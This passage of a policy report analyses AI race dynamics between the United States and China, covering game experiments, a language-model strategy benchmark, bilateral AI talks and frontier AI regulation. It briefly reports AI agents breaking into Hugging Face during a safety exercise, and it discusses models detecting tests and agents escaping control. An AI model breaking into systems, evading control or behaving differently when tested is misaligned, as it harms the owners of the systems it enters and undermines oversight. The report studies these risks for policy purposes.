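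The company that was ahead at the end won 100 points, and tied companies split the prize. But a company that won or tied could lose everything it had earned. The probability of this loss rose with the company's share of unsafe choices, up to 10%, 60% or 90%, depending on the version of the game.

In a game of nine rounds, the average length, two players who always chose the safe option would get 59 points each. Two who always chose the unsafe option would average about 61 points each if the maximum risk was 10%, 27 if it was 60%, and 7 if it was 90%. Restraint by both players would therefore slightly lower their scores in the 10% version and greatly raise them in the other two.

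Players often chose the unsafe option in all three versions. Fernández Domingos and Han had predicted that players would choose it less often at 90% than at 60%, and that a separate test of players' attitudes to risk would help explain their choices. The data supported neither prediction.

Further analysis suggested that players copied each other. Among players who had just chosen the safe option in a level race, the odds of choosing the unsafe option next were about 1.8 times as high if the rival's last choice had been unsafe. If half would otherwise have chosen the unsafe option, about 65% would do so after a rival's unsafe choice. Players were also more likely to switch to the safe option after a rival had chosen it, so copying can spread restraint too.

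The evidence on falling behind is weaker than the paper's title implies. When both players had just chosen the safe option, the one further ahead was less likely to switch to the unsafe option, but this effect was barely statistically significant in one analysis and not significant in another. When a player had just chosen the unsafe option against a safe rival, the same coefficients imply that being further ahead made another unsafe choice slightly more likely.

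These patterns come from a search of the data after the original predictions had failed, and Fernández Domingos and Han warn against reading them as cause and effect. An unsafe company also endangered only itself, whereas in most models of the race between America and China, a catastrophe harms both countries.

### Role-playing Washington and Beijing

*Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) reports on 43 sessions of the role-playing game Intelligence Rising, held between September 2020 and July 2024. Most sessions had 8 to 12 players in four teams, two playing governments and two playing technology companies. Each turn represents two years. Teams choose policies and divide up their research effort, openly or in secret, and a facilitator decides what happens. The teams work towards AI that would change society as deeply as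 farming or the steam engine did. When a team deploys it, a roll of the dice partly determines whether it is safe.

The paper describes tendencies and gives few counts. Companies almost always raced when their research was public. Teams agreed to slow down or to develop the technology jointly in only a few games, and usually at least one team with large research resources then broke the agreement. In almost every game, the facilitator explicitly offered the team that was about to deploy the chance to delay for safety, but no team took it.

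In quite a few games, the side that was behind attacked the leader to stop it from finishing. The prospect of sabotage had evidently not deterred the leader, as the standoff described in *Superintelligence Strategy* would require. Other events also changed the course of play:

- Hackers stole research secrets or finished models, which could wipe out a lead in the final turn.
- American elections that replaced a Democratic president with a Republican one usually damaged trust and existing agreements.
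- In about a third of the most recent games, China used force to take over Taiwan's chip factories, mainly to gain compute. This slowed the American companies but did not stop AI development.

The best outcomes came when players recognised the danger early, built trust over several years of game time and signed agreements with strict verification. This favours explicit agreement over tacit coordination, at least according to the people who ran the game.

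Three facilitators had a large influence on the results because they helped to design the game, judged the players' actions and wrote the paper. They had record forms for only 17 of the 43 games and relied partly on memory for the rest. They also set out to explore a race and to raise awareness of catastrophic risk, so the design partly explains how often players raced.

The timing of choices also matters. Dal Bó and Fréchette note that cooperation tends to collapse near the end of a game when players know its length in advance. A team that decides whether to deploy in the last minutes of a session has no later turns in which to benefit from restraint.

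According to Gruetzemacher and colleagues, the Chinese teams were usually more predictable than the American ones and more consistent in reducing risk. However, none of the in-person games took place in China, so the Chinese teams' play is better evidence of how people elsewhere imagine Beijing than of how Beijing would act.

### Language models as players

*GT-HARMBENCH* (Cobben, Huang and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 language models on 1,535 dangerous scenarios, each based on one of six standard games. OpenAI's GPT-5.1, one of the models tested, wrote the scenarios from a catalogue of AI risks. In one, a defence minister must choose between limiting autonomous weapons and deploying them quickly, while a rival state faces the same choice. Each side chooses once, and in the main results the same model plays both sides.

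The table shows how often the models' choices led to the best combined result for the two sides.

| Game | What makes it difficult | Scenarios | Best combined result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | Each side gains by defecting, whatever the other does | 490 | 47% |
| Chicken | Each side gains by pressing on if the other yields, but both lose heavily if neither does | 379 | 77% |
| Stag hunt | Cooperation pays only if the other side cooperates too | 317 | 57% |
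| Coordination | Both must pick the same option without talking | 180 | 80% |
| Battle of the sexes | Both want to match but prefer different options | 141 | 47% |
| No conflict | Nothing, since this game is a check | 28 | 100% |

Cooperation rates varied widely around the averages. In the prisoner's dilemma, Claude 4.5 Opus cooperated 98% of the time and Grok 4.1 Fast 2%. Some models cooperated less in the stag hunt than in the prisoner's dilemma. Claude 4.5 Opus's rate was 70% in the stag hunt, and GPT-5.2's was 31%, compared with 59% in the prisoner's dilemma. A self-interested player would cooperate more in the stag hunt. These models may be responding more to the moral tone of the story than to its incentives.

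The effect of framing supports this reading. When Cobben and colleagues added numerical payoffs to the stories, the models reached the best combined result in the prisoner's dilemma and chicken less often, by 10.6 percentage points on average. When the prisoner's dilemma was presented only as payoffs, without a story, the models defected about 91% of the time.

Cobben and colleagues also gave six of the models ways to coordinate. The most effective was a trusted mediator who privately recommended a move to each side. It raised the share of best combined results across all games by 31 percentage points, from 62%, while binding contracts raised it by only 3 points. In chicken, messages and contracts made results worse because models that learned that the other side would yield often pressed on. The share of games in which neither side yielded rose from 6% to 26% with messages and 38% with contracts.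 A country that announces restraint could face the same problem if its rival sees the contest as a game of chicken.

### From players to governments

In all three kinds of study, the two sides often raced when both would have gained from restraint. Players in the laboratory experiments also often cooperated without any agreement, so tacit coordination is possible even between people who know nothing about each other. The role-play found hardly any restraint.

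The games' rules may explain this difference better than differences between their players. The laboratory games have visible moves, many short rounds and no final prize, whereas Intelligence Rising has secret moves, long turns and a technology that can decide the game. The online AI race combined visible moves with a large final prize, and its players often took risks. Restraint between the two countries therefore seems more likely if AI development is gradual and each can see what the other is doing. The language-model experiments add little on this point because the models had no chance to respond to a rival's move.

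None of these studies can establish how likely governments are to hold back. The volunteers at Harvard played for a few dollars and took 1.3 seconds on average to choose a move. Governments have much more to lose and can gather intelligence and consult advisers before they act. Higher stakes might make leaders more careful, or more afraid of being the only one to hold back, and experiments with small payments cannot show which.

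Teams in Intelligence Rising do debate their choices, but many players know what worries the designers. At least 39 of the 43 games included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so. Five games took place at conferences of the effective altruism movement, many of whose members are concerned about AI risk. Even these players never delayed deployment, though one might expect them to be more cautious than a government. But they may have expected a game about dangerous races to end in one, and a bad dice roll had no real consequences for them.

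Language models have no country to protect, and their training data probably includes many accounts of how people ought to play these games. Cobben and colleagues searched the models' written reasoning for signs that they had detected a test, and found them in only 0.34% of cases. That makes it less likely that the models behaved well because they were being tested, but doesn't rule it out, because a model may detect a test without mentioning it. A more basic problem is that the results depend heavily on which model plays and how the researchers word the scenario. Even if a government's choice would resemble one of these results, the benchmark doesn't show which one.

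## What the two governments say at home and to each other

The American and Chinese governments' own statements are more direct evidence of what they want, which studies of volunteers and language models cannot show. But officials speak to voters, companies and each other, and may cite a rival to defend a policy they would have chosen anyway. Their statements are therefore most useful when they give a reason for a choice or promise something specific.

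### American aims

The American government describes AI as a race it intends to win. Its AI Action Plan of July 2025 is titled *Winning the Race*, and Rendall and colleagues quote the administration's promise to "dismantle unnecessary regulatory barriers". The plan is broader than its title suggests. It also encourages businesses to adopt AI, backs research into controlling AI systems and, as Brookings' *China is running multiple AI races* points out, supports open-source models.

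In 2024 the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which can only advise Congress, recommended a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI. The later Action Plan did not go that far and left frontier models to private companies. The commission's proposal is evidence that some people in Washington wanted a national race to AGI, but not that the government had started one.

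In September 2026 President Trump resisted calls to slow down. Rendall and colleagues quote him as saying "WHOEVER WINS AI, WINS!" and insisting that the United States would stay ahead of China. When Xi visited the White House on 24 September, he urged safeguards while Trump resisted curbs, according to The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026). Trump said he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

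Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, who leads the American side in the AI talks with China, gave the clearest reason for not slowing down. The Center for American Progress' *The U.S. and China Must Explore Pacing the Frontier* (2026) quotes him as saying on 8 September, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause." Taken at face value, this describes racing, because his reason is the rival's conduct. It does not show how fast American companies would go without a Chinese rival. The government also acted more cautiously than it spoke. According to the paper, it had spent the previous few months setting up a secret system that amounted to licensing frontier models.

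### Chinese aims

China's aims are harder to establish, because its official plans list many goals and outside readers disagree about which ones matter most. Kyle Chan (2026), a fellow at the Brookings Institution, told a committee of the US House of Representatives that Chinese policymakers are not trying to achieve AGI. He thinks they want to use AI as a general-purpose technology that improves many industries and services. His main evidence is a series of national programmes, including the "AI Plus" initiative, which China's cabinet, the State Council, set out in August 2025.

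Gong Ke, who directs an institute for AI strategy at Nankai University, described AI Plus in similar terms at the World Economic Forum in Davos in 2026. He said that the document mentions neither AGI nor chips, according to the transcript in Geopolitechs' *A Davos Discussion on China’s “AI+” Policy*. Its main targets concern adoption, with AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own) and smart devices to reach a "diffusion rate" above 70% by 2027 and above 90% by 2030. Gong added that the government understands the importance of AGI and chips but puts more emphasis on spreading AI through the economy.

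The AI Plus document doesn't mention AGI, but this is limited evidence that the Chinese government isn't pursuing it. Chan draws a comparison with chips, which the document also leaves out, even though he describes China's effort to make its own as "Manhattan Project-like". The government could likewise pursue AGI through other programmes and not mention it in a plan about adoption.

The Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing's AI Strategy* argues that AGI is a top priority of the party-state, and that frontier research and wide deployment support each other. The article quotes enough official Chinese language for readers to test the argument.

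| Text | Words or aims that the article quotes | Does the passage name AGI? |
|---|---|---|
| National AI plan, 2017 | "data-driven general artificial intelligence mathematical models and theory" | Yes, as a subject for research |
| Xi to the Politburo, 2018 | Venture into uncharted areas of AI and seize the initiative in global competition | No |
| Beijing city measures, 2023 | "exploring new paths toward AGI" | Yes, as an aim of the city's research |
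| Xi to the Politburo, April 2025 | Seize the opportunity and "win the advantage" | No |
| Industry ministry meeting, June 2025 | Plan both general and industry-specific large models | No |
| AI Plus, August 2025 | Scientific models, AI agents and "AI-native enterprises" | No |

The central texts support the claim less strongly than the article suggests. The article calls Xi's 2025 speech a "tacit endorsement of AGI" and describes parts of AI Plus as "AGI-adjacent", but these are interpretations. It also says that national policy in 2017 and 2018 did not use the Chinese term for AGI, although the term appears in the passage it quotes from the 2017 plan.

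The term *tongyong rengong zhineng* can mean either AGI or general-purpose AI. The Politburo, the party's top leadership body, used the term in April 2023 when it called for attention to the technology's development. More than 120 enterprises entered a competition in Inner Mongolia for applications of *tongyong* AI, presumably working with ordinary large models.

The evidence from below the central government is stronger. In 2020 the city of Beijing and two national ministries backed a new institute to build general agents with core human cognitive abilities. The Jamestown Foundation also quotes the head of Alibaba as calling AGI a certainty and superintelligence the ultimate goal. Chan acknowledges that Alibaba and DeepSeek talk about achieving AGI.

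The documents therefore fit neither reading completely. Parts of the Chinese state fund research towards AGI, so the claim that policymakers do not pursue it is too strong. But none of the quoted passages sets a date for AGI or calls for reaching it before the United States, and the targets Gong described are for adoption.

Even if adoption is China's main aim, it may partly be a response to scarcity. Chan attributes China's approach both to government priorities and to limited chips and capital. Yutong Zhang, president of the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, said at Davos that her company had known from its first day that it could not simply use more compute. A government may also prefer to present a policy as a choice when it would have had to follow that policy anyway.

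After Washington relaxed its controls on Nvidia's H200 chip, Beijing limited imports to favour Chinese chipmakers, according to Brookings. This decision helps to separate the two causes because it would be strange for a government that wanted the most capable model as soon as possible. It could make sense, though, in a race lasting many years.

China's aims for AI have shifted over time. Carnegie Endowment's *China's AI Policy in the DeepSeek Era* (2025) reports that the success of DeepSeek's R1 model in early 2025 gave China's leaders new confidence. They invited AI pioneers to high-level party meetings, encouraged local governments to deploy AI faster and promised better AI laws. More recently, worry about jobs has grown. Sheehan's *China is getting worried about AI & jobs* reports that fears of structural unemployment now seem to extend to senior officials. If those fears slowed deployment,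 the cause would be domestic and have little to do with the pace of American development.

### Is the race an American story?

Rendall and colleagues argue that the story of an AI race has taken hold in the United States, while China does not yet seem set on racing to superintelligence. They cite "The most dangerous fiction", a 2026 book chapter by the Cambridge researcher Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh on the rhetoric and reality of the race.

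Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* traces American fears of losing the race back to 2017, when China's State Council published its aim of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. The defence contractor Booz Allen and the think-tank CSIS then presented the contest as at least as important as the space race in a sponsored magazine article. Transformer argues that the idea of a race has damaged debates about AI rules in both countries and undermined cooperation between them.

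Companies that want fewer rules can also gain from the idea, even if they sincerely believe it. Rendall and colleagues quote Mark Zuckerberg, the head of Meta, on the importance of speeding up American innovation and slowing down rivals.

But China's government announced its ambition before the American reaction, so the United States did not invent the competition over AI. Xi has also described AI as a matter of global competition since at least 2018. The claim is more plausible in Rendall and colleagues' narrower version, which concerns superintelligence, because a country can want to lead the world in AI without believing that whoever builds superintelligence first wins everything.

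Another reply is that Chinese models may put pressure on American companies whatever Beijing's goal is. Chan puts the best of these models several months or more behind the American frontier. China's leaders could also quickly adopt AGI as a goal if a breakthrough made it look close, much as they changed their outlook after R1.

The dispute matters because tacit coordination requires each side to hold back in response to the other. If Beijing cares mainly about adoption, it gives up little by moving slowly at the frontier, and its slow pace is not a signal to Washington. If American officials nevertheless believe that China is racing, they have a reason to race too, even in a stag hunt, where both sides do best if both hold back. Their racing could then lead Beijing to start racing as well.

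### Talks up to the September summit

The two governments held their first official dialogue on AI in Geneva in May 2024, as Joe Biden and Xi had agreed at a summit the previous November. In November 2024 the two leaders affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons, but neither promised to develop AI more slowly. Rendall and colleagues doubt that every nuclear power would keep humans in control of that decision. The Soviet Union built a "dead hand" system to automate launch decisions, and a weaker state that was losing ground might be tempted to do the same.

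Sheehan reports that the two governments agreed to start a new dialogue on AI after Trump visited Beijing in May 2026. In July a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said that China would work with the United States to implement the leaders' consensus on AI, according to Global Times' *China ready to work with US to deliver on leaders’ AI consensus* (2026). He did not say what the consensus was.

Before the next summit, the Chinese state broadcaster, China Central Television (CCTV), posted two principles that many observers took to be Beijing's conditions for the talks. It said that the two sides should distinguish genuine security threats from technological competition, and that the United States should prove that any rules applied equally to its own companies. CCTV also raised the possibility of jointly testing, and perhaps regulating, capabilities that could cause serious harm. The American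 government, also before the summit, floated the idea that AI companies in both countries should "police themselves" and share information to prevent AI-linked cyberattacks.

The Center for American Progress wanted the two governments to discuss slowing frontier development. It argued that self-interest was reason enough, because an AI system that escaped control and caused chaos could threaten the Communist Party's rule. It suspected that the party fears an American company's model more than a Chinese one. If so, Beijing has a stronger reason to want American restraint than to restrain its own programme.

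The table compares these proposals with the results that the White House announced after the summit, as Berkowitz reports them.

| Proposal | Made by | Announced result |
|---|---|---|
| A channel for urgent warnings | Center for American Progress | Agreed, but without a clear list of incidents to report |
| A date for further talks | Center for American Progress | A meeting by November |
| A distinction between security threats and competition | CCTV and Center for American Progress | None |
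| Proof that rules bind American companies | CCTV | None |
| Joint testing of dangerous capabilities | CCTV | None |
| Self-policing by AI companies | American government | None |
| Open publication of research on controlling AI | Center for American Progress | None |
| Talks on slowing frontier development | Center for American Progress | None |

Bessent and Vice Premier He Lifeng had prepared the dialogue and the warning channel. China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) described the exchanges between the two teams as "candid, in-depth and constructive", a diplomatic phrase that reveals little about what they discussed.

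The two governments described the outcome of the Xi-Trump summit differently. The White House announced a channel for incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on risks and benefits. Foreign Minister Wang Yi spoke of making good use of existing AI dialogue mechanisms and jointly preventing misuse and abuse, according to The New Indian Express' *Xi-Trump summit advances strategic stability in China-US ties* (2026). The two sides may have had different dangers in mind, since an incident can be accidental while misuse is deliberate. Neither description included a limit on how fast or how far either country could develop AI.

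### The November meeting

Bessent outlined the next round at a dinner in New York on 10 November. He expected the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also said they had agreed to set up a direct channel to warn each other of serious incidents. VOA's *Trump–Xi talks to test progress on trade, SI and strategic stability* (2026) points out that he did not say whether the channel was working.

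Xie Feng, China's ambassador, spoke at the same dinner. According to *贝森特：美方将在深圳APEC会议期间同中方重点磋商“超级智能”* (2026), from the Chinese news site Phoenix (凤凰网), he called for cooperation in trade, technology and culture, and only Bessent discussed the risks of AI.

Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. They discussed AI, but it is unclear whether the promised round of the dialogue took place. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026), the official Chinese account, does not mention a separate session. It quotes Xi as saying that the two countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's risks and keep it under human control, but it does not record an agreement on AI.

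American officials claimed more. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* quotes Bessent saying that both leaders opposed launching any major military operation "without a human being involved". He added that this had nothing to do with competition, and that American companies needed to keep their lead as a defence against dangerous Chinese models. No written statement mentioned the understanding. Like the wartime restraint on poison gas, it limits how a country may use a weapon but leaves the country free to build a better one.

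It would also be much harder to check than the restraint on gas. A foreign observer cannot tell whether an officer approved a strike or had time to think about it. Kitsch Liao of the Atlantic Council, an American think-tank, told VOA that commanders under pressure could come to rely on a machine's recommendations unless governments define which decisions humans must make. More than a week after the meeting, neither side had explained how the understanding would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026).

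On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would create "joint guardrails" for AI, because the technology might be "too super". KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) calls this a new move for a president who had argued that regulation would help China. Trump gave no details of what the guardrails would be or when they would apply. Mint's *Trump, Xi Agreed on AI Curb in Military Action, Bessent Says* reports that he had also said both leaders wanted regulations. In Shenzhen, however, he had opposed "any form of globalist regulation". The statements are compatible if he objects to international bodies but would accept a deal with China.

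Trump also had reasons at home to change his tone. A growing number of technology outages had put him under pressure and led him to replace the White House's cyber director, and voters in both parties had opposed unlimited growth in data centres. His new interest in guardrails is therefore weak evidence that he was responding to Chinese restraint.

By the end of November the two governments had agreed to keep talking and to warn each other of serious incidents, but they had not agreed to limit the training or release of frontier models. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the United States had tightened its limits on Chinese access to advanced chips, which China opposed, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026).

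### How talks could support tacit restraint

Talks can make tacit restraint easier without ever mentioning it, for example by preventing false alarms. In July 2026, nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, during a safety exercise. If agents broke into a Chinese government network in the same way, Beijing might take it for a deliberate American attack and speed up its own programme. A quick warning could present the break-in as an accident, though Beijing might not believe it.

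Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, told VOA that unauthorised access by an agent would be a likely reason to use the channel. Each government would first have to require its large AI companies to report serious incidents to it. The two governments would then have to agree on which incidents to report to each other and assign technical staff to the work. None of this would limit how fast either country develops AI, but the companies' reports would give each government more information about the AI development it was restraining.

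Talks could also change what each government expects of the other. In the worked example's stag hunt, a government should hold back only if it thinks there is more than about a 34% chance that its rival will too. If talks raised Washington's estimate from 25% to 40%, restraint would become its better choice, even without a promise from Beijing. The same change would make no difference in a prisoner's dilemma played only once.

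Sheehan argues that a detailed conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought hard about a risk and worked on safeguards, while acknowledging that officials can claim to take a danger seriously without doing anything about it. Such conversations would give each government some evidence of the other's understanding, if not of its intentions. Without that evidence, leaders are likely to assume that their rival is ignoring safety to go faster.

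The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described could give the two countries a limit to coordinate on. Schelling thought that rivals need an obvious limit, and AI has no natural one. If both countries used the same test for whether a model can evade human control, each could come to expect the other to stop when a model failed it. Each would still need a way to learn whether the other had run the test and acted on the result.

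Such exchanges carry risks. Sheehan notes that working out how to test for a dangerous capability can come close to working out how to build it. An incident report that explains how an agent escaped might also reveal how capable it is, and in *Racing to the Precipice*, the leading team can become less careful when it learns that a rival is close. Triolo expects the channel to last only if it protects sensitive information. Even if the channel lasts, a government could report every accident promptly and still develop AI as fast as possible.

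### Why little more may be attainable

Chris McGuire of the Council on Foreign Relations, a former National Security Council official, thinks September's modest results may already be close to the most the two countries can achieve. In VOA's account of his argument, the United States is ahead in AI, but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. This makes cooperation difficult, because a limit could erode the American lead or prevent China from overtaking. McGuire still sees value in talks that help both governments understand the risks and build some confidence.

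His explanation depends on what China wants. If Chan is right that policymakers care mainly about efficiency and adoption, Beijing would give up less by accepting a limit on the largest training runs than McGuire's argument implies. The argument is stronger if the Jamestown Foundation is right. A small gap is also not always an obstacle. In the model by Roussel and colleagues, two equally capable countries can sustain a mutual pause at a lower level of danger than a leader and a distant follower can.

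The shortage of things to trade may be a greater obstacle. Beijing objects to American chip controls, so easing them would be an obvious reward for Chinese restraint. But Sheehan argues that Washington should refuse this bargain, because a government that improves safety only as a concession is unlikely to do it well. The United States could instead offer to slow its own development, but Bessent ruled that out in September.

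Other experts expect small steps. Sam Bresnick of Georgetown University told VOA that the most realistic aim was for the two countries to discuss how each sees the risks and what it can do about them within its own system. Melanie Sisson of the Brookings Institution thought that even a modest agreement could be a basis for later cooperation. The history of nuclear restraint gives this some support, since Bunn and Holloway believe that secret talks preceded every successful conditional measure after the Cuban missile crisis.

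Neither government has publicly offered, as Eisenhower did in 1958, to stop for as long as the other side stops. Bessent came closest when he said that America cannot pause because China will not, which implies that a Chinese pause might change the American position. The Center for American Progress notes that the remark could equally mean that nothing China did would change American policy. Only a Chinese offer to pause would show which reading is right.

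## What the law in each country requires of frontier developers

A government can slow its own developers by law without waiting for its rival. Whether the American or Chinese government has done so depends on what its rules cover. A rule about training could delay, shrink or stop a training run. A rule that covers only release still lets the developer build the model and use it privately, and a rule about content or disclosure may not even delay the launch. A developer can benefit from a model it never releases, especially now that frontier models write some of their own code (Associated Press, *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms*, 2026).

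No published rule in either country caps the size of a training run. The rules differ in how close they come to one.

### China regulates the public launch

China's main rules are the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, in force since August 2023. They apply to services that generate text, images or other content for the public in mainland China. Providers of services that could shape public opinion or mobilise people, including almost any general chatbot, must carry out a security assessment and file their algorithms with the Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator.

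Technical guidance from 2024 requires the provider to prepare at least 2,000 questions that might draw out forbidden or harmful content, such as incitement to subvert the state or discrimination. In a random sample, at least 90% of the model's answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95% of a sample of questions it should not answer. A model that meets both targets could still be able to break into a computer network.

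The measures exempt companies, universities and research institutes that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in China. A developer can therefore train a model of any size and use it for its own research without filing anything. The measures affect training mainly by requiring developers to use data from lawful sources and to respect copyright and personal information. These requirements can slow a developer down and rule out useful material, but they do not limit compute.

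The Chinese developer Baidu presented its chatbot, Ernie, in March 2023 but opened it to the general public only at the end of August, once it had official approval. In June, before the approval, Baidu announced a more capable version of the underlying model. The approval process delayed the launch without stopping development. It has not kept many providers out either, since the regulator had registered 302 services by the end of 2024 and registered hundreds more in 2025.

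At the World Artificial Intelligence Conference in Shanghai in July 2026, Alvin Wang Graylin found that Chinese regulators still concentrate on information security and political content, and pay less attention to catastrophic misuse or loss of control (Graylin, Triolo and colleagues, 2026, *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*). Developers generally treated safety as a matter of compliance. Kristy Loke, another contributor to the report, adds that the State Council told regulators to issue timely, narrow prohibitions and not to deter good-faith innovation.

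Later rules have done little to change this. An amendment to the Cybersecurity Law, in force since January 2026, added an article on AI. It commits the state to supporting research, training data and computing infrastructure and to improving risk monitoring, so it offers developers at least as much help as supervision. Rules on services that imitate human personalities followed in July 2026. Their draft dealt with matters that concern a finished product, such as emotional dependence and reminders that the user is talking to a machine.

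The second version of China's AI Safety Governance Framework, from September 2025, comes closer to addressing the dangers that might justify a pause. It discusses loss of control and the misuse of AI to make weapons, but it is not binding. Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, reports a growing network of Chinese institutions that can test advanced models. The most capable may be the Shanghai AI Laboratory, which also builds its own models. Triolo sees little public evidence that the laboratory has the legal power to require access to another developer's model before release, or that its findings automatically affect regulatory approval.

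In July 2026 Reuters and the Financial Times reported that Beijing was considering tighter export controls on advanced AI models, after meetings with large technology companies about restricting foreign access. Such a rule would determine who could use a model abroad. It might affect training indirectly by reducing developers' revenue, which would leave them less money for compute. Graylin writes that Chinese developers earn a growing share of their revenue outside China.

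A US export rule is the law most likely to shrink a Chinese training run. Suppliers now need a licence if they know that a data centre abroad will provide large amounts of advanced computing power to a Chinese company, according to Katten's *Commerce Department Releases New Export Rules For Advanced AI Chips* (2026).

### American states ask for disclosure

The United States has no comprehensive federal law on AI. According to Slaughter and May's *Frontier AI And Federal Cybersecurity Oversight* (2026), legislators in 46 states had introduced more than 1,800 AI bills by July 2026. Most state AI laws do not affect the pace of frontier development. Illinois, for instance, regulates the use of AI in recruitment.

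California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act took effect in January 2026 and applies to developers that train a model with more than 10^26 calculations. Those with annual revenue above $500 million must publish and follow a framework that explains how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. They must also send state officials summaries of the risks from using their models internally, so the law covers some models that the public never sees. All developers covered by the law have 15 days to report a serious safety incident, or 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger.

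The duty to follow the published framework is the part most likely to affect training. If a company promises in its framework to stop a training run when a model passes some danger threshold, breaking that promise violates the law. But the company writes the framework and can change it, provided it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days. The largest fine is $1 million per violation, which is 0.2% of the annual revenue of the smallest company subject to the further duties.

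New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, has thresholds much like California's. It gives developers 72 hours to report an incident and allows fines of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

In 2024 California's legislature passed a bill that would have regulated training directly, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it. The bill would have required developers of the most expensive models to have a written safety protocol and a way to shut a model down before they began to train it. Even this bill would have delayed a training run only until the developer had both in place.

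### What the federal government has done

In 2023 President Biden ordered developers to tell the government about training runs above 10^26 calculations and to share the results of their safety tests. Officials would have learned of a large run in advance, but the order gave them no power to stop it. Trump revoked the order on his first day back in office, as NYU Stern's *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* notes.

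In June 2026, after Anthropic's Mythos model had raised fears of AI hacking, Trump signed an executive order, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). The order directed the Treasury and two security agencies to develop a classified test of models' hacking abilities within 60 days, according to McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* (2026). A model above a certain threshold counts as a "covered frontier model", and its developer may give the government early access to it. Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security, Early Government Access* (2026) advised developers to consider allowing up to 30 days for this access in their release schedules. The test can only be run on a working model, so the procedure has little effect until most of the training is over.

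The procedure is formally voluntary. The order states that it does not authorise "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting" for developing or releasing models. Just Security argued that Trump could not lawfully have imposed such a system unless he cited an existing statute or Congress passed a new one, and that the courts would have blocked any attempt.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary too. Trump signed it with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI, Google, Meta and Nvidia, and it includes no Chinese developer. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) says it covers internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (CNA, 2026) reports that on 3 December the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by the end of the year and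 to have minimum standards for internal controls by 31 January 2027. An auditor might find a fault that persuades a company to stop a training run, but the company would be acting out of caution.

The government also has few people to check what companies tell it. Its testing centre in the Commerce Department receives $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. In November the American centre had no permanent director and had stopped publishing its research, according to the Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026).

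The table compares the main measures. The last row describes a draft bill, which is not law.

| Rule | Trigger | Main duty | Penalty | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| China's generative AI measures, 2023 | A public service that could shape opinion | Test content and file before launch | Warning, order to correct, or suspension of the service | Restricts data, not size |
| China's Cybersecurity Law amendment, 2026 | None specific to frontier models | The state supports AI and monitors its risks | None attached to the AI article | None directly |
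| California's frontier law, 2026 | 10^26 calculations, with more duties above $500 million in revenue | Publish and follow a safety framework, report incidents | Up to $1 million per violation | Could enforce a company's own promise to stop |
| New York's RAISE Act, 2027 | Much like California's | Publish a safety framework, report incidents within 72 hours | Up to $1 million, then $3 million | Much like California's |
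| Executive Order 14409, 2026 | A classified test of hacking ability | Up to 30 days' early access for the government | None in the order | None directly |
| Commerce Department directive, June 2026 | Foreign access to two Anthropic models | Obtain an export licence | Penalties under export law | Could slow research by foreign staff |
| White House accord, 2026 | Signature by the company | Auditors, internal controls, board oversight | None | None required |
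| SAFE AI Act, draft | Frontier development | Meet federal safety standards | Government can block release | Could limit growth in capabilities or inputs |

### Nineteen days without Fable 5

The Commerce Department's directive in the table is the clearest evidence that a state changed a developer's timetable. On 12 June 2026, ten days after Trump signed his order, the department told Anthropic that it needed an export licence before any foreign person could use its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. News Anyway's *Anthropic Fable 5 Export Controls Lifted After White House Talks* (2026) explains that the requirement also applied to foreigners inside the United States. Officials feared that users could get round Fable 5's safeguards. Anthropic disputed how serious the flaw was but complied, and both models went offline for users worldwide.

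The department lifted the controls on 30 June, and Anthropic began restoring access the next day. Mythos 5, the more powerful model, returned only for a vetted group of American organisations. OpenAI also accepted a government request to limit the first release of GPT-5.6 to "a small group of trusted partners", according to NDTV Profit's *US Lifts Export Controls On Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 And Mythos 5* (2026). OpenAI warned that such oversight should not become the long-term default.

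The interruption started with the government's order, affected the models the order named and ended soon after the government withdrew it, as one would expect of regulation. But Anthropic had already trained both models. The order may have hindered work on its next model, because foreign employees also lost access to the company's best models for their work, but there is no sign that the order stopped a training run.

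The directive also showed that Washington could use export law to take a model off the market without a licensing system, which Just Security had doubted it could impose. Companies that declined a voluntary review now had reason to fear the same treatment. The Center for American Progress called the result "an emerging system of de facto licensing". In June, *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the Foundation for American Innovation, a think-tank usually sceptical of regulation, reached a similar view.

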